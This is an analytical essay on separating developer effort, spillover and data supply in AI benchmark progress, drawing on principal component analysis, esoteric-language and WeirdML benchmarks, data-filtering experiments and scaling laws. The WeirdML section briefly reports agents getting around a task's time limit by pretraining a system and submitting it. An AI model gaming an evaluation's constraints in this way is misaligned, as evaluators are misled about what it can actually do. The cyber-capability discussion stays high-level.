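Differences in priority should also show up in a large table of scores, even if laboratories say nothing about them. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, from late 2025, looks for them with principal component analysis, which combines benchmark scores into weighted sums called components. The first component captures as much of the variation between models as possible, and each later one captures as much as possible of what remains.

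Epoch used benchmarks created in 2023 or later and models with at least eight scores. For a model with several reasoning settings, it took the best result on each benchmark. It converted scores between 0 and 1 to log-odds, then estimated the many missing scores from the five most similar models, giving closer ones more weight. This estimation may make similar models look even more alike.

The first component captured about half of the variance. Its weights were all positive and fairly even, including 0.30 for GPQA's science questions, 0.23 for SWE-bench Verified and 0.19 for FrontierMath Tier 4's research-level mathematics problems. A model with a high value on this component tends to do well on all the benchmarks, so Epoch calls the component general capability.

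Epoch then compared the components with those from random data of the same shape. The second component was borderline significant, and the remaining ones looked like noise. Seven benchmarks made up over 80% of the second component's weight:

| Benchmark | What it tests | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| The Agent Company | Office work in a simulated company | 0.42 |
| OSUniverse | Tasks on a desktop computer | 0.37 |
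| OSWorld | Tasks on a desktop computer | 0.35 |
| Factorio Learning Environment | Building factories in a video game | 0.33 |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | Research-level mathematics | −0.26 |
| VPCT | Predicting from a picture where a ball will land | −0.28 |
| VideoMME | Questions about videos | −0.35 |

The five models with the highest values were all Claude models, from two versions of Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude Opus 4, and the five with the lowest values were all from OpenAI. A colleague who looked at the pattern said, "it's Claude", though the analyst had at first interpreted it as skill at acting over many steps combined with weakness in vision and mathematics.

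A negative weight on FrontierMath means only that Claude did worse there than its general level would predict. It does not show that training Claude to use computers made it worse at mathematics. The weights of any two components must be orthogonal, meaning that their benchmark-by-benchmark products add up to zero. Since the general component has only positive weights, every other component must have both positive and negative ones.

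The component also matches Anthropic's priorities less closely than its nickname suggests. SWE-bench Verified does not have one of the seven largest weights, although software is the domain most associated with Claude. The models least like Claude on this component include both GPT-5 and GPT-4o-mini, a small, cheap model, so a low value is hardly a sign of strength in research mathematics.

Known differences in training can produce a much clearer pattern. On BigCodeBench, a set of programming tasks, *BenchScope* (2026) found that the second component separated models specialised for code from general-purpose ones. Scores on this component would correctly rank a pair containing one model of each type 94% of the time. Yet the component explained only 3.8% of the variance, so developers' choices can be easy to recognise in the scores even when they account for little of the variation.

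### One ability or many

Epoch offers two explanations for the strength of the general component. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on seemingly unrelated tasks, so a developer who improves it raises scores on all of them. In a "contingent" world, models have many separate abilities, and developers must improve each one separately. Scores still rise together because customers want models that can do many things, so developers invest in all of these abilities.

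AI has at times resembled each of these worlds. AlphaGo was better than any human at Go but could do nothing else. Early large language models, by contrast, beat specialised systems at many language tasks after training only to predict the next word of ordinary web text.

The general component cannot show whether progress in one domain helps another, because effort common to all domains would also produce it. Suppose that coding and mathematics are unrelated abilities, so that progress in one never helps the other, and that every laboratory spends on both in proportion to its budget. Richer laboratories would lead in both, and if budgets grow, newer models would beat older ones in both. A single component could then capture nearly all the variation.

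Epoch AI regards the Claude component as slight evidence for the contingent world. Anthropic concentrated on coding with AI agents, and its models did not become exceptional at advanced mathematics without further investment. Epoch acknowledges that this evidence is weak. The component is only borderline significant. The five Claude models also share a developer, and probably much of their data and design, so they are closer to one observation than five. Poor image processing could also explain part of the pattern, even if effort did not differ between domains.

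Epoch considers developers' heavy spending on specialised data, such as reinforcement-learning environments, to be stronger evidence. It is still not conclusive, because training on one kind of task may also improve others. Epoch suggests testing models on something unusual that was absent from their training, which is the idea behind studying untargeted domains.

Correlations between benchmarks are similarly ambiguous. Across 17 benchmarks, Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.73. It was 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category, such as two tests of coding, and 0.68 for benchmarks in different categories. If laboratories' priorities strongly affected the rankings, the gap would probably be larger.

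Release dates inflate these correlations, because a model from 2025 will beat one from 2019 on almost any test. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) found that release date alone accounted for 47% of the variance in scores on GSM8K, a test of school mathematics, and 72% on GPQA. Even if nothing else connected the two tests, this would give them a correlation of √(0.47 × 0.72), or about 0.58.

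Across 19 models and five benchmarks, the general component explained 90% of the variance. It still explained 77% after Krakauer removed the time trend, so improvement in newer models does not fully explain the result. However, removing the time trend would not remove the effect of budget differences between laboratories.

Krakauer also found signs that models have begun to specialise. On four benchmarks, the general component explained 92% of the variance among models released between March 2023 and March 2024, but only 64% among those released from September 2024. The later group contained four models, too few to confirm a second factor. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) analysed 156 models on 10 benchmarks and found a single factor that explained 75% of the variance.

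In 2026 researchers extended Epoch's index from one ability to four, which they called fluid intelligence, scientific knowledge and reasoning, agentic capabilities, and legacy question answering. The four-ability version predicted held-out scores better than the one-ability version. But only 6% of the possible scores were available, and repeated runs produced different axes for the abilities until the researchers added assumptions, including that new models in a family tend to improve on earlier ones.

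The four axes group tasks differently from the usual domains. Research mathematics falls under scientific knowledge, while software repair and freelance office work both fall under agentic capabilities. Separate axes do not by themselves favour the contingent world, because they could result either from laboratories working on each ability separately or from general training improving some abilities faster than others.

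### Work that reaches rival laboratories

The worked example assumed that A's coding effort had no effect on B. In practice, B probably benefits from some of it. If A's effort raises B's coding score by a third as much as it raises A's, the estimate is too low because the comparison subtracts B's gain from A's. An estimate of 15 points would then mean that the effort raised A's score by 22.5 points.

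One laboratory's spending can benefit another through shared suppliers. The Information, which covered OpenAI's change of strategy in Peers's *OpenAI, Musk and Focus*, has also reported that Mercor's fast growth relies on the biggest AI companies. Mercor recruits experts to write and mark training tasks. If Mercor learns to produce better coding tasks for one laboratory and then sells similar ones to another, both benefit from the first laboratory's spending.

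Distillation, or training one model on another's outputs, can have the same effect. Towards AI describes SYNTHETIC-1, an open dataset of 2 million checked solutions in mathematics, coding and science generated by DeepSeek-R1. A laboratory that trains on this dataset gets some of the benefit of DeepSeek's work without repeating it. Because the dataset covers both mathematics and coding, the benefit might largely cancel in a comparison of those two domains, but it would distort a comparison between coding and writing.

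Researchers who change employers take their knowledge of successful methods with them. An analyst could compare scores before and after a well-known team moves, but laboratories often hire such teams while increasing their budgets.

### Budgets, published scores and earlier strengths

A laboratory with more computing power usually does better in every domain. Difference-in-differences removes this advantage only if it is the same size in both domains. If laboratory A's extra computing power adds 20 points in coding and 5 in mathematics, the estimated effect of prioritizing coding is 15 points even if A does not prioritize coding.

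Differences in computing power are large enough to matter when comparing laboratories. In *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026) studied 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025, excluding reasoning models. They related the log-odds of a model's score on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, to its training compute, with separate effects for developers and release periods. Ten times the compute raised the log-odds by 0.79, enough to lift a score from 50% to 69%. At the frontier, compute explained 80 to 90% of performance.

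Developers also differed in how much they got from the same compute. Compared with small developers, DeepSeek was 2.3 times as efficient and Microsoft about 60 times. But models from the same company varied widely too. After accounting for developer and release period, models at the 90th percentile used compute 41 times as efficiently as those at the 10th, equivalent to the difference between scores of about 65% and 35%. Much of this variation may cancel out when an analyst compares two domains for the same model, but the remainder could still be large, so judging a laboratory's priorities from one release is risky.

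Mertens and colleagues repeated the analysis for difficult mathematics problems, which is closer to a comparison of priorities. Developer effects mattered somewhat more there, and the gap in efficiency between the 90th and 10th percentiles rose from 41-fold to 186-fold. They suggest that some developers may have targeted mathematics. However, they express these gaps as multiples of compute, so the same spread in scores would look larger if mathematics scores responded less to compute. Many of the compute figures for large proprietary models are estimates by outsiders, though the main findings held when these estimates were excluded.

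Published scores can also make a laboratory's priority look stronger than it is. Suppose a laboratory measures its coding gain on three benchmarks, each with a random error of 5 points, and publishes only the best result. The published gain will be about 4 points too high on average. If the laboratory reports all its mathematics results, its coding gain relative to mathematics will be overstated by the same amount. Epoch AI acknowledges in its *FAQ* that developers may publish only flattering scores, and limits the problem by running its own tests and using independent leaderboards. Those precautions do not help when a developer has trained towards the benchmark. Epoch AI reports some evidence that developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download, do this more aggressively, so comparing them with closed laboratories could be misleading.

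Laboratories may also prioritise a domain because they are already good at it. Anthropic wrote in its February 2025 announcement that Sonnet had been developers' preferred model since June 2024. The two versions of Claude 3.5 Sonnet that ranked highest on the Claude component also came out in 2024. Anthropic may have prioritised coding long before it said so, or it may have done so because its models had turned out to be good at it. OpenAI and Google seem to have prioritised coding because they were behind. Quartz reports that OpenAI's executives called Anthropic's rise a "wake-up call", and The Decoder reports that Google's researchers considered Anthropic's coding tools better than their own. A laboratory that starts behind may improve quickly by copying known methods, and its gains would then overstate what the same effort could achieve at the frontier.

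Scores from before the change in priorities can help estimate its effect. If A was already gaining 10 points a year more in coding than B's pattern predicted, its new priority can account for only 5 of the 15 points. This correction assumes that A's earlier advantage would have continued at the same pace, which is doubtful if success in coding attracts more users and their use helps improve the next model. Anthropic described this kind of learning from use as a goal of Claude Code, its programming tool, saying it would study how developers used the tool to inform future models.

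## Untargeted domains as natural controls

An analyst can learn little from comparing laboratories once they all pursue the same domain, but domains that every laboratory ignores may show how models improve without direct effort. An untargeted domain is one that, as far as outsiders know, no developer has trained models for or collected data on. If models improve in it anyway, the improvement must come from general training, work on other domains or text that happened to exist.

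### Two comparisons

Comparing a targeted domain with an untargeted one can show what developer effort achieves, but only if the two are equally hard. Comparing several untargeted domains with one another holds direct effort near zero, so any differences in progress reflect difficulty, data supply or spillover.

The earlier formula shows what each comparison can recover if effort is split into two parts:

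r = θ·(e + s)^λ

Here e is direct effort on the domain, and s is spillover, measured as the direct effort that would have the same effect. Suppose that a targeted domain has 15 units of direct effort and 1 of spillover, that an untargeted domain has only 1 unit of spillover, and that the targeted domain progresses eight times as fast. An analyst who assumes the domains are equally easy will conclude that λ = log 8 / log 16 = 0.75. But if the targeted domain is also twice as easy, effort accounts for only a factor of four, and λ is 0.5. Where developers favour easy domains, this comparison exaggerates the return to effort.

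Suppose one untargeted domain progresses twice as fast as another. If each receives 1 unit of spillover, θ must be twice as high in the faster domain, either because it is easier or has more data. But if the faster domain receives 4 units to the other's 1 because it resembles coding, and λ is 0.5, spillover explains the whole difference.

### Signs of neglect

A domain is a plausible control if nobody would pay for the skill, developers do not mention it in their release notes, little relevant text exists, and no public leaderboard ranked models on it before the date of the test. These four signs do not prove neglect, even together. A developer might train on a task with no market because the task is convenient. Programs in an obscure language, for example, suit reinforcement learning because a computer can check them within seconds. Developers use release notes to advertise a model's strengths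 and seldom list its training tasks there. They can also commission or generate text when little is publicly available.

Only developers can search their training data, and Epoch AI points out that without knowing what models saw in training, nobody can tell which tests are unusual for them. It also suspects that tests on which leading models do badly attract the most attention. If so, the best-known untargeted domains will be harder than most, and comparing them with coding will overstate the effect of developer effort.

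Publishing a control can also end its usefulness. A skill with no commercial value gains some once a high score on a leaderboard brings good publicity. The published problems may also accidentally enter the next model's pretraining data. The safest measurements therefore come from models trained before the test was published.

### Esoteric programming languages

Esoteric programming languages, which people invent as jokes or puzzles, come close to meeting all four conditions. Sharma and Chopra (2026) wrote 80 short programming problems for *EsoLang-Bench* and asked five leading models to solve them in five such languages. Brainfuck has only eight commands, which move along a tape and change the numbers on it. Befunge-98 programs run in several directions across a grid, Whitespace uses only spaces, tabs and line breaks, Shakespeare programs read like plays, and Unlambda builds everything from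 combinations of functions. A solution counted only if it passed all six tests.

The best models solved every problem in Python and JavaScript. GPT-5.4 had the highest score in any esoteric language, 11.2% on Befunge-98, when allowed up to five attempts with feedback. No model solved any problem in these languages beyond the easiest quarter. Giving models three worked examples raised scores by an average of 0.8 percentage points, which was not statistically significant.

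The 89-point gap does not isolate developer effort, because the untargeted languages are harder to write even when the problems and algorithms are the same. Their inventors made them awkward on purpose, and someone who knew both Python and Brainfuck well would still need much longer to write the Brainfuck. Sharma and Chopra reply that models have succeeded at olympiad mathematics and other problems far harder than these, so difficulty alone is unlikely to push scores close to zero. This argument is weak because success on hard problems in familiar notation does not show how hard an awkward notation is. Sharma and Chopra accept that a causal claim would need a controlled experiment, such as inventing a small language of matched complexity and varying how much of it a model sees in training.

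Comparing the esoteric languages with one another avoids having to match them to Python. Sharma and Chopra estimated how much training data each language has by counting the public GitHub repositories tagged with it. Python had 684,596 and Shakespeare had 11. This measure is rough. An earlier abstract of *EsoLang-Bench* put the esoteric languages' training data at 1,000 to 100,000 times less than Python's, while the later version gives 340 to over 60,000 times fewer repositories.

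Sharma and Chopra argue that the kind of failure depends on how scarce the language is. In Brainfuck and Befunge-98, models usually wrote valid programs that did the wrong thing. In the other three languages, which they class as scarcer, most programs were not even valid. Their repository counts do not quite fit this pattern, because Whitespace, one of those three, has more repositories than Befunge-98.

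Later results changed the ranking of the languages. In *Frontier Coding Agents Use Metaprogramming to Adapt to Unfamiliar Programming Languages*, Sharma, Thorat and Chopra (2026) reused the problems in four of the languages but let models work as agents that could edit files, run programs locally any number of times and submit up to three answers to each problem.

| Language | Public repositories | GPT-5.4, best result from prompting | GPT-5.4 as an agent | Claude Haiku 4.5 as an agent |
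|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brainfuck | 2,028 | 6.2% | 98.8% | 5.0% |
| Whitespace | 125 | 0% | 100% | 81.3% |
| Befunge-98 | 86 | 11.2% | 100% | 5.0% |
| Shakespeare | 11 | 2.5% | 100% | 7.5% |

The same GPT-5.4 model went from solving almost nothing to solving almost everything, so new training cannot explain the change. Whitespace, which had been the hardest of these four languages, became the easiest for Haiku, a much weaker model. An analyst who treated the original zeros as a measure of intrinsic difficulty would have badly misjudged Whitespace.

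Much of the improvement came from spillover. On Brainfuck and Befunge-98, the strongest agents often wrote Python programs that generated the required code, a technique called metaprogramming. When the researchers forbade it, GPT-5.4 solved 29 of the 80 Brainfuck problems instead of 79, and Claude Opus 4.6 solved 27 instead of 64. Generators written in JavaScript or Rust preserved most of the gain. A developer that improves its agent's Python may therefore improve its Brainfuck too. Spillover also varies between languages. Sharma and colleagues found that forbidding metaprogramming made little difference on Whitespace and Shakespeare. Developers may put almost no direct effort into any of the four languages, but the effective effort is not small and differs between them.

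Another experiment in the study comes close to measuring the return to effort. The researchers extracted general helper code from the strong agents' sessions and gave it to weaker models. Claude Sonnet 4.6 went from 12 solved Brainfuck problems to 64, and GPT-5.4 mini from 5 to 53, but Haiku only from 4 to 7. Written advice on the same strategy made little difference to any of them. A modest amount of work aimed at Brainfuck greatly improved Sonnet's score, so a lack of preparation explains most of its original shortfall. The same work barely helped Haiku, which shows that the return to effort depends on the model as well as the domain. The gains might be smaller on new problems, because the helper code came from sessions on the same 80 problems.

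Six agents that scored between 73% and 80% on SWE-bench Verified, the test of software repair, scored between 11% and nearly 100% on the esoteric languages. Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model, scored 76.8% on SWE-bench Verified and 11.3% on the esoteric languages. Targeted training may have helped weaker models catch up on software repair but not in domains that developers ignored. However, the spread of scores on any test also depends on how hard the test is, and developers reported the SWE-bench scores themselves.

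These languages may not remain neglected. Sharma and Chopra plan an official leaderboard, with at least 40 new unpublished problems every six months, starting on 1 November 2026. The new problems will protect the benchmark against memorised answers, but not against a developer that trains its model to write Brainfuck in general.

### Human languages and games

Human languages with little written text can also serve as controls. An analyst can translate one test into many of them, which keeps the content roughly fixed. Developers have commercial reasons to support a language with fifty million speakers, so languages with fewer speakers are safer controls.

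Spillover between related languages is harder to handle. A model can use its knowledge of Icelandic, Norwegian and Danish to read Faroese, while Basque has no known relatives. If a model did better in Faroese after seeing equal amounts of text in both, the related languages could explain the gap even if Faroese and Basque were equally difficult intrinsically. Translation quality can also distort the comparison, since errors are likely to be more common in languages with few professional translators. Using regional varieties of English reduces this problem, but they still differ in how much data is available.

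Chess is a poor control, even though few customers would pay for a general-purpose model to play it. People have published millions of games and extensive analysis, and developers can easily apply reinforcement learning to chess because the rules determine who won. An obscure game would be better, and a game invented after a model's training ended would be better still. An analyst could then change one rule at a time to see what makes the game harder. Progress on chess or Go could still spill over to a new board game that resembles them.

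Existing game benchmarks seem to partly measure the same ability as other benchmarks. Balrog, which tests models on a set of games, has a weight of 0.27 on the general component that Epoch AI found across benchmarks, nearly as high as the weight of GPQA, a set of science questions. This could mean that general training improves play, or that developers have worked on games without announcing it.

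### WeirdML and the missing acceleration

*WeirdML* is a benchmark of 17 tasks in which a model builds small machine-learning systems for strange datasets. In one task, the model must write a program that recognises a shape from 512 points, some of which are noise. The program must run within 120 seconds on a single graphics card. The model sees the result and can revise its program. It gets five submissions, and the best one counts. The benchmark's creator has kept the details of most tasks private.

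Comparing tasks within WeirdML holds direct effort roughly equal, since developers are unlikely to have trained for one task and not another. Between the benchmark's first and second versions, models improved greatly at classifying digits from only 26 labelled examples and a large unlabelled set. They hardly improved at predicting the results of beginners' chess games from the moves. Data supply may explain part of this difference, because a fairly standard method works for the digits, while the chess task requires the model to find useful features in the moves. The chess task may also have less room for improvement. Always guessing that White wins is right about half the time, and the benchmark's creator considers scores above 80% possible but very hard to reach.

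Comparing WeirdML with coding tasks that are equally difficult for people would be useful. However, *Introducing the WeirdML Benchmark* explains that the benchmark's creator could not provide a fair human baseline by attempting the tasks, having already seen many of the models' solutions.

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compares WeirdML with Epoch's general index, METR's time horizon and an index of mathematics benchmarks. Epoch fitted eight curves to each measure and judged them mainly by how well they predicted the following six months. Progress had accelerated on the other three measures. The best description was one straight line for older models and another for reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering. The second line began with an immediate jump in performance and was two to three times as steep. WeirdML showed no sign of acceleration, and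 a single straight line predicted it best.

Differences in effort could explain this. Developers introduced reasoning models while expanding reinforcement learning, which is easiest to apply in mathematics and programming. Epoch suggests that this training did not focus on conditions like WeirdML's, where a model has few attempts and no tools. If so, WeirdML is the untreated group in a difference-in-differences comparison, and the acceleration elsewhere comes largely from targeted training.

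Epoch may also have found no acceleration by chance, since it had only about a year of WeirdML results from before reasoning models. Suppose four record-setting models appeared at equal intervals during that year, the true trend was 8 points a year, and each score had a random error of 2 points. The estimated trend would have a standard error of about 2.7 points a year, so a 95% interval would run from roughly 3 to 13, and a later rise to 12 points a year could easily go unnoticed.

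WeirdML is also far from purely untargeted. Models solve its tasks by writing machine-learning code in Python, a skill with obvious commercial value, and its results are public. Its weight on Epoch's general component is 0.26, slightly more than that of SWE-bench Verified. If targeted programming work spills over widely, some of the acceleration should have reached WeirdML. The absence of acceleration there suggests either that the spillover is narrow or that the test's conditions masked it.

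*Agentic WeirdML* helps measure the effect of those conditions by letting models work as agents that can explore the training data, run code on a graphics card and use up to 20 million tokens per task. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 87.9%, up from 76.4% on the ordinary test, while GPT-5.5 rose from 84.9% to 88.3%. The ordinary test had therefore understated what Opus in particular could do. The conditions would have concealed an acceleration only if tools help newer models more than older ones, which the experiment can't show because it covered only two recent models.

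The agents also found a way around the time limit. In the runs that let them submit a file, Opus (on 5 tasks) and GPT-5.5 (on 4) trained a system in advance and included it in the submission. Only one of these submissions beat the best known score. The best recorded scores on each task average 92.3%, so the agents were already fairly close to the highest known level, and further acceleration would be hard to see on the raw scale. Epoch's index reduces this problem by adjusting for known maximum scores.

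Overall, the evidence only weakly favours some effect of targeted training. A second neglected benchmark with several years of results from before reasoning models would be a much better test.

### Skills that a developer says it did not train

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and restricted access to it because of its ability to find and exploit software flaws. Anthropic said it had not explicitly trained these capabilities and that they resulted from general improvements in code, reasoning and autonomy. If this is correct, the case shows how much progress spillover can produce with little or no direct effort.

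Britain's AI Security Institute reports that two years before Mythos Preview, the best models could barely complete beginner-level cyber tasks. When the institute gave Mythos Preview network access and told it to attack, the model could carry out multi-stage attacks on vulnerable networks. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) describes the model's ability to develop exploits as a "step-change" over earlier models. It could turn flaws into working components of an attack and combine those components into a complete attack. The institute also notes that cyber performance was already improving rapidly before this model.

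Other results fit Anthropic's explanation. In the model's system card, Anthropic reports a "striking leap" over Claude Opus 4.6 on many benchmarks. We would expect such a broad improvement if general training had raised the cyber scores too. But increased targeted work in many domains at once could also produce it, so the scores alone cannot confirm Anthropic's explanation.

Even if the statement is accurate, the model still received a great deal of related training. To exploit a flaw, a model has to read unfamiliar code, predict how it will handle unexpected input and keep testing until something works. Ordinary programming and debugging exercises develop the same skills. Public code and text also include many descriptions of past vulnerabilities, which could teach a model about security even if the developer did not seek them out.

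*Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that Anthropic did not train the model on security-related tasks. This is a stronger claim than saying that Anthropic did not explicitly train the model's security capabilities. The weaker claim would be true even if Anthropic had trained the model to repair insecure code as part of making it a better programmer.

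Cybersecurity also fails most of the tests for an untargeted domain. Companies pay for it, public contests measure skill in it, and researchers have written about it extensively. The Mythos case is therefore poor evidence about the intrinsic difficulty of cybersecurity, but it does illustrate the danger of measuring effort one domain at a time. A regression that recorded cyber effort as zero would attribute the gain to cybersecurity being easy, although years of expensive work on coding probably produced much of it. To estimate how much, Anthropic would have to train a comparable model without the coding work and test both models on security.

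### Text removed on purpose

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) ran this kind of experiment on biology in *Deep Ignorance*. They pretrained several language models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters. One model learned from ordinary text. For others, they first removed documents related to biological threats, hoping to make models that would stay safer after public release.

Their strictest filter discarded every document containing at least two terms from a list, or 8.42% of the documents in the main stage of pretraining. They repeated a little of the remaining text so that every model trained on the same total amount. Because the models had the same design and almost the same training, this comparison is much cleaner than any between commercial models. However, filtering changes the supply of data rather than the effort developers direct at a domain.

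The researchers tested the models on biology questions that serve as a relatively harmless substitute for dangerous knowledge. When models had to assess each possible answer without seeing the others, the filtered models scored close to chance. Their general knowledge and common-sense reasoning showed no clear decline. Filtering also lowered multiple-choice scores, but those are harder to interpret because always choosing the longest of the four answers was right 46% of the time on the original test. The researchers therefore also prepared a set of questions that were harder to guess.

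The filtered models still performed well on biology questions when the researchers supplied a passage containing the answer. General training had taught them to draw answers from scientific text but had not supplied the missing facts. In the esoteric languages, by contrast, an agent could use its skill in Python to make up for its weakness in Brainfuck. Domains that depend on particular facts may therefore be more sensitive to data supply than domains where general skills and tools can compensate.

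O'Brien and colleagues similarly suspect that filtering works well for precise scientific knowledge, because only a small share of documents contains it, but less well for general tendencies such as producing toxic text. They report that Lee and colleagues reached similar conclusions about filtering with models of up to 500 million parameters. The effect could differ in the much larger models that companies sell, which may be better at inferring missing facts from the remaining text.

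The missing knowledge was also hard to restore in the filtered models, even with further training on about 300 million tokens of relevant text. This does not necessarily mean that the subject is intrinsically hard to learn. If the discarded documents were of average length, the filter removed about 42 billion tokens from the main stage of pretraining, and the later training replaced less than 1% of that amount. The comparison is imprecise because the filter also removed many documents that had little to do with biological threats.

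The design would be more useful for comparing domains if researchers removed the text on two subjects and returned it in equal, gradually increasing amounts, testing the models at each step. If one subject's scores recovered faster, unequal amounts of text could not explain the difference, but spillover from the rest of the training data still could.

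## Scaling curves from base models trained for no particular domain

An outsider can rarely be sure that developers have ignored a domain. Researchers can avoid this problem by training their own family of base models on general text. The models share one design and one mixture of text and differ only in training compute. Testing every model on many domains gives each domain a curve of error against compute. Because the design and text mixture stay the same along the curve, a change in a developer's priorities cannot explain why error falls faster in one domain than in another. The difference must come from the domain itself, the text available about it, or what the models learn from other text.

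Analysts can also use the curves as a baseline for commercial models. Suppose a tenfold increase in pretraining compute cuts a model family's error in some domain by 20%. If commercial models cut theirs by 60% with the same increase, general scaling explains only part of the improvement, and targeted work may explain the rest.

### The relative scaling law

Held, Hall and colleagues (2025), in *Relative Scaling Laws for LLMs*, trained 255 models for this purpose, 85 on each of three datasets. The Common Pile contains only public-domain and openly licensed text, including many academic and legal documents. DCLM Baseline consists of filtered web pages, and Nemotron-CC combines web pages with machine-written rephrasings. The compute budgets ran from 10^18 to 10^20 arithmetic operations. At each budget, the team tried several model sizes, giving larger models less text to keep total compute the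 same, and kept the best combination of model size and amount of text.

They assume that error follows a power law:

E = αF^(−β)

Here E is error (not effort), F is training compute, α sets the overall level and β is the scaling exponent. Dividing one domain's error by that of a baseline domain gives the relative scaling law:

G = γF^Δβ

G is the ratio of the two errors, γ is the ratio of the two values of α, and Δβ is the baseline's exponent minus the other domain's. If Δβ is negative, the other domain improves faster, so it catches up with a baseline that started ahead. If Δβ is positive, the other domain falls further behind.

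Held and colleagues applied this to MMLU, a multiple-choice test of many academic subjects. They measured loss, which is lower when a model gives more probability to the correct answer. For models trained on Nemotron-CC, loss on science, engineering and mathematics questions fell from 2.45 at the smallest budget to 1.56 at the largest. Loss on humanities questions, which include law and philosophy, fell from 3.16 to a predicted 1.61. Compute grew by a factor of 100, so the exponents are

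β_science = ln(2.45 / 1.56) / ln 100 = 0.098

β_humanities = ln(3.16 / 1.61) / ln 100 = 0.146

and Δβ = 0.098 − 0.146 = −0.048. Ten times the compute cuts the loss by about 20% in science and 29% in the humanities. The ratio of humanities loss to science loss falls from 1.29 to 1.03, so the gap almost closes. An analyst who tested only the smallest models would have called the humanities the harder domain, but by the scaling exponent they are the easier one.

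The groups of subjects also converged with the other two bodies of text, though at different speeds. The table shows how far each group lagged behind science at the smallest and largest budgets, by the study's measure.

| Training text | Humanities | Social sciences | Other subjects, including health and business |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common Pile | 29% to within 5% | 16% to within 5% | 19% to within 5% |
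| DCLM Baseline | 21% to 12% | 8% to 2% | 4% to none |
| Nemotron-CC | 21% to 4% | 9% to none | 8% to none |

With DCLM Baseline, the humanities remained 12% behind, about three times the gap with Nemotron-CC. The questions and model design were the same, so the difference must come from the training text. Held and colleagues point out that web pages contain little sound legal and philosophical material. This does not fully explain the gap, because the Common Pile has plenty of legal documents and still started with the largest humanities gap.

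Fitting a simple power law can also make a domain look slow to learn when some of its text is unpredictable. Suppose that two domains both start with a loss of 2, and that the learnable part of the loss shrinks with an exponent of 0.2 in each. In the first domain the whole loss is learnable, so 100 times the compute reduces it to 0.80. In the second, half of the initial loss comes from details that no model could predict, so the total falls only to 1.40. Fitting E = αF^(−β) would give the second domain an exponent of about 0.08, less than half the true value for its learnable part. An analyst would need to estimate the unlearnable loss separately before treating Δβ as a difference in intrinsic difficulty.

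### Regional English and data supply

Varieties of English make a better test of data supply than academic subjects do, because they differ less in ways other than the amount of text available. Held and colleagues used written texts from the International Corpus of English, which follows a common plan to sample each country's English from speakers with at least a high-school education. They used American English as the baseline.

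All varieties improved with compute, but some fell further behind American English. For each tenfold increase in compute, the gap shrank by 0.3 to 0.5% for Canada and hardly changed for Singapore. The gap grew by 0.5 to 0.9% for Sri Lanka and by 0.3 to 0.8% for Nigeria. With the Common Pile, Singapore started slightly behind Nigeria and overtook it at about 6×10^19 operations. By 10^20 operations, Singapore was about 2% behind American English and Nigeria about 5%.

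These slopes correlated with the number of English speakers online in each country when linguists collected the corpus, at 0.82 to 0.84 across ten national collections, depending on the training text. With ten times as many speakers, the slope was about 0.3 to 0.4% better per tenfold increase in compute. The varieties' starting levels had no clear relation to the number of speakers.

Data supply is a natural explanation. Developers are unlikely to have worked hard on written Canadian English while neglecting Sri Lankan English, but people in countries with more internet users write more of the web pages that end up in training data. But with only ten points, the correlation of 0.82 has a 95% interval from about 0.4 to 0.96, and repeating the comparison with three bodies of text does not add any countries. The number of internet users is also only a proxy for the amount of text. Canadian English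 closely resembles American English, so training on American text could explain part of Canada's advantage.

A second experiment complicates the explanation. When Held and colleagues enlarged the models without adding text, the gaps between varieties changed much as before. When they gave a small model of fixed size more text, all varieties improved and the gaps stayed almost constant. Extra text from the same mixture keeps each variety's share the same, which may be why the rarer ones did not catch up. A larger model may learn patterns that a small model misses because it learns more common ones instead. Changing the shares would be a more direct test.

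Hamidieh, Mackey and Alvarez-Melis (2026), in *Domain-Aware Scaling Laws Uncover Data Synergy*, studied such changes in 52 open models with documented training text. They started from a common scaling law that separates model size from data:

L = L∞ + A·N^(−α) + B·D^(−β)

L is the loss, L∞ is the part of the loss that no amount of training removes, N is the number of adjustable parameters in the model, and D is the amount of training text. β is then allowed to depend on how the text was divided among eight domains, such as code, mathematics, books and law.

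On HumanEval, a test of short programming problems, the exponent β was 0.45 for models trained on the full mixture of an open collection called Dolma and 0.18 for models trained on the mixture without its code. Ten times as much text therefore removes about 65% of the data-dependent part of the loss in the first case and 34% in the second. The problems were identical, so β depends on the training text as well as the domain. An analyst who saw only the second group of models might conclude that programming is intrinsically difficult.

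Their estimates also show spillover. Mathematics text raised the HumanEval exponent even more than code did, while books and encyclopedias lowered it. A law based only on model size and total text explained 41% of the variance in HumanEval results on held-out models, and accounting for the text mixture raised this to 92%. Hamidieh and colleagues call their estimates associations because the models' mixtures differed in only a few independent ways. But 30 of the models came from experiments that deliberately removed particular kinds of text. The team also trained new models on mixtures that the estimates ranked as best and worst, and the results came out in the predicted order.

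### Capability boundaries

Base-model curves leave out post-training, where developers can most easily direct effort at one domain. In *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) collected scores for about 7,000 models to find how well the best post-trained ones perform at each level of pretraining compute. This best performance is the capability boundary. If a domain's boundary rises over time, developers are getting more out of the same pretraining compute.

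The best score at each level would tend to rise with the number of attempts, as leaderboard records do, and one unusual model can distort it. Among the models built on Meta's Llama 3.2 1B, one with "Benchmaxx" in its name scored 48% on hard mathematics problems, while the next best scored 8%. The researchers did not investigate the cause.

They therefore estimated the 0.98 quantile, the score that 98% of models at a given level of compute do not exceed. Their curve is

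q(z) = y₀ + L·σ(a + bz)

where z is the logarithm of pretraining compute and σ is an S-shaped function that rises from 0 to 1. The boundary starts near y₀ and levels off at y₀ + L. When fitting the curve, they penalised an underestimate 49 times as heavily as an overestimate of the same size, which pushes the curve towards the top of the scores. At 10^24 operations, the estimated boundary was 83% for IFEval, a test of following instructions, 54% for the hard mathematics problems and 42% for GPQA's science questions.

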